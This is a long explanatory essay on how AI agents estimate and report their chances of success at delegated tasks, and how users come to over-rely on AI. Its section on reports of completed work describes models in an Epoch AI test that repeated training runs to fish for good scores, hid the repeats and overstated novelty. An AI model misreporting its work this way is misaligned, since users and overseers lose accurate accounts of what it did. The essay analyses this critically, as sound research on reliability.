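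The results are a little better for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The eight models in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) initially forecast near-complete success and lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their judgements afterwards were more accurate than their forecasts but also more confident, and their calibration error was still between 9% and 35%. The finished work may have been more informative here because these agents could check their surroundings, whereas the code reviewers couldn't run anything. An assistant that can test its work should therefore do so before estimating whether the work succeeded.

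Developers may also be able to predict whether a model will succeed more accurately without asking it. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the numerical activity inside a model as it chose its actions. On three kinds of programming task, this consistently worked better than confidence scores based on the model's output. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

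### What a false estimate costs

Suppose a delegated task saves the user $100 if it succeeds and costs $150 to put right if it fails. If p is the chance of success, delegating is worth

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

dollars on average. This is positive when p is above 60%. In general, if success saves S and failure costs F, the threshold is F/(S + F).

The table applies this to the average estimates that the three models gave after the work.

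| Model | Stated chance | Promised gain per task | True chance | Actual gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | +$32.50 | 35% | −$62.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | +$42.50 | 22% | −$95.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | +$2.50 | 27% | −$82.50 |

All the stated success rates are above the threshold, though the true rates are well below it. Gemini would have told a user deciding beforehand that it had a 99% chance of success, which implies an expected gain of $97.50. Searching for bugs would have changed the decision only for Claude, whose average estimate dropped to 47%, while GPT and Gemini still averaged just over 60%.

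A user can also make a weak assistant worth using by reducing the cost of failure, which lowers the threshold. If a backup and an automatic test reduce that cost to $20, delegation pays off when the chance of success is above 17%, and a 22% chance yields an average gain of $6.40 per task. For the migration, keeping the old database running until someone has checked the new one may be much easier than predicting whether the job will work.

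### An estimate, a correction or a record

When the user can't make failure that cheap, they need a better number than the assistant's own estimate. A developer can recalibrate the estimate by comparing past estimates with what happened. One common method, Platt scaling, replaces each estimate s with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

and chooses a and b to fit the past results. With GPT's estimates after the work, Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the 0.30 from searching for bugs.

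Recalibration can reduce calibration error without making the estimates more informative. A model that gave every task a 35% estimate would have had a calibration error of zero. When estimates contain little information, the fitted value of a is close to 0, and every task gets nearly the same probability. Recalibration also leaves the ranking unchanged as long as a is positive, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58.

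Over 100 tasks with a 35% success rate, a user who believes GPT's average estimate delegates all of them and loses $6,250. Telling the user that each task has a 35% chance of success prevents this loss, because the user then delegates none. But the user also misses out on $3,500 from the 35 tasks GPT could have completed, because recalibration can't identify them.

A correction can also become wrong when the tasks change. If another user's tasks are easier and GPT succeeds at 80% of them, an assistant that still reports a 35% chance of success will cost that user $50 for every task they decide not to delegate.

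The other option is to report how often the assistant has succeeded at similar tasks. The three messages might look like this for the same assistant:

| Message | What the user would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I think I have a 73% chance of success." | Delegate, and lose $62.50 on average | Too high |
| "When I say 73%, I succeed about 35% of the time." | Not delegate | Nearly the same for every task |
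| "I completed 7 of the last 20 tasks like this one." | Not delegate | Leaves out anything unusual about this task |

Even a short record can settle whether to delegate. If the assistant has succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 18% to 57%, which is entirely below the threshold. If it has succeeded in 16 of 20, the interval is about 58% to 92%, which includes the threshold, so the user would probably gain by delegating but couldn't be sure.

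"Similar" has to be defined fairly narrowly, because one overall success rate would hide large differences between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform on the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). At the stakes above, a user would gain an average of $47.50 by delegating each check and lose an average of $87.50 by delegating each inference coding task, so the user should delegate the checks but not the inference coding.

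The record also has to define success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes November tests in which none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. An average score of 65% therefore doesn't mean a 65% chance of getting usable work.

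For most delegated tasks, a record is the best starting point of the three. The assistant can adjust that estimate when it knows something specific about the task, such as that the database is ten times larger than any it has moved before. If the assistant has no record, saying so is more useful than inventing a percentage.

### Time horizons as a record

Most users won't have results from twenty similar tasks, but published tests can serve as a rough substitute. The nonprofit METR summarises the results of such tests as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on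 new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's standard method fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. One can write it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time an expert would need, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows what a horizon of 27 hours would imply for two invented values of β.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
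|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a ten-hour task | 73% | 62% |
| Longest task with a 60% chance | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest task with a 98% chance | 33 minutes | 40 seconds |

The horizon gives a usable first guess for a threshold of 60%, but hardly any guidance for a job that must almost never fail, because there a small change in the curve moves the answer from half an hour to less than a minute. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warns that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. METR's whole set contained about 230 tasks in March (METR, 2026).

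Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR's intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction, and fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the rate of improvement hardly changed.

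How long a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks got little harder for AI as the time a person needs rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily harder after that. A good record on three-minute tasks is therefore reasonable evidence about half-hour ones, but a good record on half-hour tasks is much weaker evidence about five-hour ones.

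The kind of task matters even more. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. In its November tests, models also did worse on work that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

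Ordinary work may differ from the tests by more than these adjustments allow for. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with records of how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But even a gap a third as large would change most decisions about delegation. The migration might take an expert ten hours, well within the horizon, and still be a poor job to delegate if nobody has documented the old tables.

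### Reports of work already done

An assistant's own reports are a poor source for counting its successes, so a record based on them is unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to try to invent a new way of training AI models. The aim was to match a recent human method that neither model had seen.

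GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, yet both write-ups implied success.

The models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the good ones. Selecting runs this way raises the reported score by chance, even when the method is useless. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both models also overstated how new their methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by rebuilding part of the human method, which it probably knew from training, and didn't mention where the idea came from.

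The models' working notes show that both knew the repeats would falsely raise their scores, and Claude Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, the problem is different from an inflated forecast, because recalibrating the models' confidence wouldn't have made them include the missing runs in their write-ups.

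This was a single, unusually hard research problem, so it doesn't show how often assistants misreport routine work. But the write-ups misled mostly by leaving things out, which a user can't detect by reading more carefully. In the migration, the assistant could truthfully report "All 200 sampled records match" about a fourth sample after finding errors in the first three. The user needs the log of every check, or a test that the assistant can't choose to repeat.

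The success rate that a user sees before delegating a task should come from automated tests or from people who used the results. It should not come from the assistant's grading of its own work, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

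## Why users over-rely even when uncertainty is shown

Suppose an assistant reports that it is 90% confident in the phone numbers it converted. The user accepts them without checking, and the drivers end up calling strangers. There are at least four possible explanations. The 90% figure may have been far too high. Checking may not have seemed worth the effort. The user may have thought the figure meant that somebody had already checked the numbers. Or they may have wrongly assumed that the assistant's judgment was better than their own. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a more accurate figure won't help a user who has no time to check.

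### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave some participants wrong confidence figures. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a simulated AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then made their final choice. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average confidence differed between groups, at 60%, 70% or 80%.

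In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photos without feedback and then judged thirty more. In the second, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice which answers were right and whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The table uses the paper's measures of misuse (following wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice).

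| Average confidence | Help during practice | Adopted advice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
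| 60% (too low) | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

Inflating the displayed confidence by ten points raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of the people who saw the inflated figures noticed that they were too high.

With help, 74% of people recognised the AI's overconfidence, and misuse fell to 32%. But they also rejected more correct advice, so their accuracy barely improved. They trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as good as before. Correcting a confidence figure is therefore better than warning people that it is wrong.

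Inflated confidence can occasionally help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen whenever the AI is better at the task than its users and they rely on it too little. But that is a poor reason to inflate confidence figures, because inflated figures would mislead a user who is deciding whether to delegate a task.

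Misuse was still 28% when the AI was calibrated, so wrong figures can't be the whole explanation. Users also have to understand what a correct figure means. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no relevant medical training to judge 15 photos of moles, three of which showed skin cancer. The AI judged 12 of the photos correctly. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the model's raw percentage, and one saw a calibrated percentage. A fourth group saw the calibrated figure as frequencies: out of 100 similar cases, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign.

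Only the frequencies had the intended effect of making people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was more confident. Calibrating the percentage made no visible difference. But people shown frequencies didn't accept fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly contradicted someone's first answer, they switched to its answer 44% of the time with no figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with frequencies. Each rate is based on about 20 cases, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

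Paying closer attention to an AI's confidence may not prevent errors, because the AI can be highly confident when it is wrong. In one case, the AI called a photo of a cancer benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had at first correctly identified it as cancer. People who follow the AI's confidence more closely in such a case are more likely to give up a right answer.

### When checking takes too much effort

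A check is worth doing when the chance of a mistake is higher than the cost of the check divided by the loss it would prevent, and this threshold can differ between an employee and their company. Suppose checking the phone numbers takes $10 worth of the employee's time, and a mistake would cost the company $400 but cause the employee only $40 worth of trouble. The company wants a check whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%, while the employee has reason to check only above 25%. Accurately displaying a 10% risk therefore wouldn't change what the employee does, even though the company would want a check.

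In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people to test whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

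The highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance when the maze was largest, a 50-by-50 grid. The researchers had predicted a benefit on medium mazes too, so an explanation apparently has to save people a lot of effort before it reduces overreliance. In the other studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow (a highlighted line instead of written directions like "left, up, right") and when a correct answer paid more.

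This is good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend. However, mistakes in the maze explanations were unusually easy to spot, because a wrong route always hit a wall. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may have no such visible flaw. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, reports that explanations alone can make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources tend to make them accept fewer wrong ones. For the migration, ten old phone numbers beside their converted versions would be more useful than a paragraph about the conversion method.

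Chatbots seldom make their answers easy to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges. In 368,644 of them, a user replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation that they could have checked. About 32% of those chatbot answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 29% of the time. Others may have checked elsewhere, which the records don't show.

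### Making people think first

An interface can make people think before they accept an answer, instead of making the answer easier to check. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several in an experiment with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photos of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the photos.

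Two simple designs presented the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made people answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how well people found the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
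| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Stating the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The forcing designs did, but people who used them still performed much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Forcing also did not improve accuracy overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If these rates carried over to an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would reduce people's accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting an error would do much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

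Users also liked the forcing designs somewhat less. They rated them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were lower too, though those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people who trusted or liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may arise because trusting people follow any AI more readily, but a designer who chose an interface by its ratings could still end up with the less safe one.

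The benefits were also uneven on the whole task, which included the substitute. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking went from 2% to 11% correct answers. Others went from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

Cognitive forcing is hard to apply to delegation, because nobody will carry out a migration themselves before looking at the assistant's work. A possible substitute is to ask the user, before they open the report, how many accounts they expect in the new database. Someone who has written down 44,000 is more likely to notice that the report lists 41,000.

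### When the display replaces the check

A confidence display can also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. The most direct evidence is that diagrams of reasoning steps made people open fewer links. People also scrutinized answers less after clarifying questions, which may be a related effect.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a situation closer to delegation. They asked 72 people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more, gaining five cents for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Half saw the AI's prediction before choosing between it and their own, while the rest had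 to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the AI's prediction.

Showing confidence figures made people rely on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, and the researchers found no sign that hiding the AI's prediction weakened this effect. Relying on it more was reasonable because the figures were well calibrated. But people who hand a case to the AI because of its confidence figure, without seeing its prediction, have no other protection if the figure is wrong.

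Some users check an answer by asking the assistant that gave it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. People who let more of these errors into their final work tended to:

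- skip reading the task carefully at the start;
- copy and paste whole passages;
- return to the chatbot's answer repeatedly;
- move around the page in large jumps;
- hesitate, ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accept the error anyway.

People who kept fewer errors read the task closely and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, and people who know little about a subject may both copy more and miss more errors. Still, designers shouldn't treat a follow-up question to the assistant as an independent check.

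Other evidence suggests that showing uncertainty can encourage checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 lay people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Those who were shown the AI's uncertainty reasoned more deliberately, which reduced their overreliance. The study was small and qualitative, so it is better evidence of how people think than of how often they avoid errors. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users also asked for evidence or confirmation more often when answers were hedged, and such requests became slightly more common relative to outright disagreement. But assistants may hedge most on questions where users would have sought evidence or confirmation anyway.

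Professionals can misread uncertainty too. Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecasts of staffing needs with nurses and shift planners, who often misinterpreted the range around each forecast and felt less confident in their decisions.

### When users can't tell whose judgement is better

Even a perfect confidence figure gives the user only half of what they need, because they also have to know how likely they are to be right themselves. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability a, the user is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

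a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

The AI is right in more than half of its disagreements with the user exactly when its chance of being right, a, is greater than the user's, h. Suppose the AI displays a 60% chance of being right. A user who is 70% likely to be right should keep their own answer, because the AI is right in 39% of their disagreements. A user who is only guessing should switch, because the AI is then right in 60% of them.

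In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people predicted incomes with help from an AI. People were right 65% of the time alone, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but didn't improve their final accuracy. This may be because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were on average less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. Someone who overruled the AI because its confidence was low would usually have made the prediction less likely to be right.

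The skin cancer study was more promising in this respect, because most participants were initially right about two of the AI's three errors, but they didn't know they were right. Those who recognised the cancer that the AI confidently called benign were only 63% confident on average.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

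Telling users what kinds of mistakes the assistant makes may help. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in three domains where describing where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors. A user who can read foreign phone numbers and knows that the assistant often mishandles them has good reason to trust their own judgement about them.

### Standing notices

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. Like any caveat attached to every answer, it can't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

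*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the one they had not chosen. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

The notice had no large effect on the students as a group, but the trial is weaker evidence about overreliance than its title suggests. The researchers deliberately made each case ambiguous, so students who changed their minds weren't necessarily accepting an error. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. The estimate is also imprecise enough to be compatible with the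 notice halving or doubling the odds that a student would change their mind.

Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it might mean the notice made some students think harder without changing their decisions. In the earlier experiment with law school questions, a disclaimer improved reliance on one task but not on another, which also suggests that the effect varies. A designer can keep the notice, but shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

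### When the assistant declines to answer

An assistant can keep a user from accepting a doubtful answer by declining to answer, but users dislike this even more than getting a wrong answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it did give were wrong.

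People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong ones, then refusals. They weren't simply fooled by the wrong answers, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones on a five-point scale. When there were two refusals, giving a short reason, such as not having found enough information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance.

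In this study, refusals didn't make participants think the AI's other answers were more accurate. They were right, because half of those answers were wrong in every group. An assistant that declined to answer the questions it would have got wrong might earn more trust over time. The participants also had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. A user whose drivers rang forty strangers because the assistant had converted phone numbers incorrectly might have preferred to read "I couldn't convert these numbers reliably."

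Even so, the ratings suggest that training on users' preferences would reward guessing over declining. When an assistant declines, it should explain why and complete whatever part of the task it can.

### Testing a display before release

Because the same kind of display can help in one setting and harm in another, a designer should test it on the people and tasks it is meant for. The test needs outputs that are known to be right or wrong:

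1. Collect typical outputs, such as reports on converted fields, and establish which are right. Add realistic errors if there are too few.
2. Run the assistant's real confidence score on every output, so that the display misses as many errors as it would in use.
3. Randomly assign users to see the outputs with or without the display.
4. Record whether users accept each output, whether they open the evidence for it, and whether they identify the error.
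5. Compare the results separately for right outputs, errors that the display flags and errors that it misses.

The errors should go into a copy of the data, and users should be told about them afterwards. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully and relying on it. These steps should be recorded separately, since someone may open the right file and still overlook the mistake.

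Suppose 200 users each judge 20 outputs, five of which are wrong. The display flags three of the five wrong outputs and three of the 15 correct ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented results | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right outputs | 90% | 89% |
| Accepted wrong outputs | 60% | 46% |
| Accepted errors that the display flags | 60% | 30% |
| Accepted errors that the display misses | 60% | 70% |
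| Opened the evidence for flagged errors | 50% | 75% |
| Opened the evidence for missed errors | 50% | 30% |
| Identified flagged errors | 35% | 60% |
| Identified missed errors | 35% | 25% |

In the first two rows, users with the display accept far fewer wrong outputs and almost as many right ones. Their d′ rises from 1.0 to 1.3, so they have become better at telling them apart. But the other rows show that they have also begun to treat unflagged outputs as safe. When the display misses an error, they open the evidence less often than users without the display, and they accept the error more often.

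Whether this matters depends on what the errors cost. An assistant that is wrong 4% of the time makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs. If accepting an error costs $400 and rejecting a correct output costs $20, the display saves about $2,050, assuming the acceptance rates still hold. But if the errors it fails to flag cost $2,000 each, perhaps because nobody discovers them for months, the display loses about $510. The designer would then need another safeguard for unflagged outputs, such as an automatic test.

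The acceptance rates may not hold where errors are rarer, because users who meet an error in one output out of 25 will probably check less than those who meet one in four. The designer should therefore also run long sessions with few errors. Each group judges only 200 missed errors, so the 95% interval for the ten-point rise in acceptance is roughly 1 to 19 points, and it widens after accounting for each user having judged two of those errors.

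If users still accept too many errors, further comparisons can help to find out why.

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence is wrong | Flag exactly the outputs that are wrong | Users accept far fewer errors |
| Checking takes too much effort | Put the evidence beside the output | Users check more and find more errors |
| The display replaces the check | Compare unflagged errors with the same errors in the group without a display | Users with the display check them less |
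| Users misjudge their own ability | Have users judge some outputs before they see the assistant's answer | They give up right answers for wrong ones |

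## What to report before, during and after a delegated task

An assistant that works alone for a weekend has to decide when to report each doubt as well as how to word it. The user could answer a question on Friday, but there may be nobody to answer it on Sunday, and by Monday the assistant may have deleted the old tables.

### Before the work

On Friday, the assistant should raise doubts that only the user can settle and that would change the plan. Most of these concern specification (do the closed accounts move?) or intent (if the copy runs late, does the user care more about the Monday deadline or about keeping the old system running?). Most factual doubts can wait, because the assistant can look up the answers over the weekend. The assistant should also raise doubts about its own competence on Friday, because they affect whether the user should delegate the job at all and on what terms,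 such as whether to insist on a trial run and whether to let the assistant delete anything.

To decide whether to delegate, a user has to compare the assistant with whoever would otherwise do the job, which is often the user. People judge their own ability badly. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this with 449 people in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019; published in a journal in 2022). Participants chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs and earned five cents for each right answer. Some of them could hand any photo to an image-recognition AI, and the researchers told them how accurate it was.

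| Who labelled the photos | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, choosing which photos to give the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, choosing which photos to give people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did worse than if they had handed every photo to the AI, and their small lead over people working alone could be due to chance. The AI was much better at choosing which photos to delegate. It gave people every photo for which its confidence was below 71.7%, which was people's average accuracy. The researchers calculated the AI's result afterwards by combining its answers with those of people who had labelled every photo.

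The problem was the hard photos, which fewer than 70% of people labelled correctly on their own. People delegated the hardest of these about as often as the easier ones. In a second experiment with 453 people, the researchers explained a better rule, which was to delegate any photo unless completely certain of the label. People then delegated much more, but their accuracy rose by only about two points, which could be chance. When the computer applied the rule for them, accuracy rose by 2.7 points and still didn't differ significantly from the AI's. People had some idea of their own ability, since they correctly labelled 43% of the photos they kept when least certain and 87% when most certain. But they couldn't pick out the photos on which they would beat the AI.

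These participants knew the AI's accuracy, so telling users only how competent the assistant is probably won't make them delegate well. *Enhancing AI Use* tested showing people the AI's certainty before each decision to delegate, and showing them afterwards whether the AI had been right. Either one alone had no effect on joint performance or made it worse. Showing both led people to delegate more often and more sensibly, apparently because they could check the certainty figures against the outcomes. For the migration, the assistant could give its forecast on Friday and repeat it next to the result on Monday. It could also ask who would do the job otherwise, and whether that person has moved this database before.

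The 87% result supports handing parts of a job back to people, but it depended on an AI whose average confidence matched its accuracy, both at 77%. Agents overestimate their own success, so they would hand back too little. A failed test is a safer trigger than the agent's confidence. For example, the assistant could return the phone numbers that don't convert cleanly.

A report on Friday might read:

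> I need two answers before you leave. Should the 3,200 closed accounts move as well? And if the copy runs late, should I miss the Monday deadline or take the old system offline to speed it up? I'm assuming that "the new database" means the live one, not the test copy. I have no record of moving a database this large, so I'll copy 500 accounts first and send you the result by four o'clock. If that goes badly, someone who knows the old tables should take over. I've tested my passwords for both systems. I won't delete anything this weekend.

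### How doubt accumulates

For 50 independent steps at 98% each, the chance that all are right is only 36%. The exact formula, which also covers dependent steps, is

P(all right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀,

where q_k is the chance that step k is right given that every earlier step was. With independent steps, every q_k is 98%. With dependent steps, a clean record so far changes the odds for the next one.

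Suppose the assistant understands the old database correctly in 80% of such jobs and then gets 99.5% of steps right. In the other 20%, it misreads the structure and gets only 92% right. The average is still 98% per step, but the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.8 × 0.995⁵⁰ + 0.2 × 0.92⁵⁰, or 63%. After 20 right steps, the assistant has probably understood the database, and the chance that the next step is right rises to 99.1%. An early test of that understanding is valuable because it separates jobs with a 78% chance of having every step right from jobs with less than a 2% chance.

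| Change to the 50-step job | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|
| None: independent steps and no repairs | 36% |
| Errors cluster in the jobs where the assistant misread the database | 63% |
| The assistant repairs half of its errors | 61% |
| The assistant repairs nine in ten of its errors | 90% |
| A final test catches 90% of bad results but repairs nothing | 36%, or 85% if the result passes |

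The last row assumes that the test never rejects a good migration. The test doesn't make success more likely, but it gives the user much more information about the result.

In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much dependence between steps affects the chance of an error-free run. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, and counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps, which treats them as independent, predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps and 14% after 50. The actual figures were 62% and 27%.

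Multiplying the true rates was too pessimistic, but multiplying an agent's stated confidences can be far too optimistic, so an assistant shouldn't use its confidence in each step to calculate its chance of finishing a job this way. A different model answered chains of four maths questions and got 42% of the chains right. Multiplying its true accuracies predicted 37%, while multiplying its stated confidences predicted 84% on average. Overconfidence at each step distorted the forecast about ten times as much as dependence between steps did.

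Recovery also helped less than the table suggests it could. In the household tasks, the first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama 3.1 8B. The agents got back to where they had been before the error in about six runs in ten, but finished the task in only 10% and 8% of these runs, compared with 51% and 32% of all runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the damage. The tasks that produced errors were probably harder too, which would explain part of the gap. Time is similarly limited over a weekend, so an assistant that spends Saturday repairing a table may have too little time left for the copy.

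### Steps that can't be undone

Two moments in a task can carry the same risk but call for different reports, because the right report depends on the value of pausing. That value is the average outcome if the assistant pauses minus the average outcome if it continues. Lin and colleagues, who take the idea from earlier work, call it the intervention advantage.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the copy missed some refund records worth $5,000 to the company. Before the assistant deletes the old tables, pausing to ask the user costs $5. If the question would lead the user to find the gap, it saves $500 on average, for a net gain of $495. An hour after the deletion, the risk is still 10%, but pausing would only lose $5, because even a perfectly calibrated warning can't bring the records back.

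Waiting to ask also has a benefit, because the assistant learns more as it works. It can do all the reversible steps first and ask just before the irreversible ones, when it knows the most and hasn't yet destroyed anything. Some steps are less obviously irreversible than a deletion. For example, once the company's website starts saving orders in the new database, going back to the old one would lose those orders.

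Irreversible steps may be rare enough for the assistant to ask about each one. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A migration probably has a higher share, but still only a handful.

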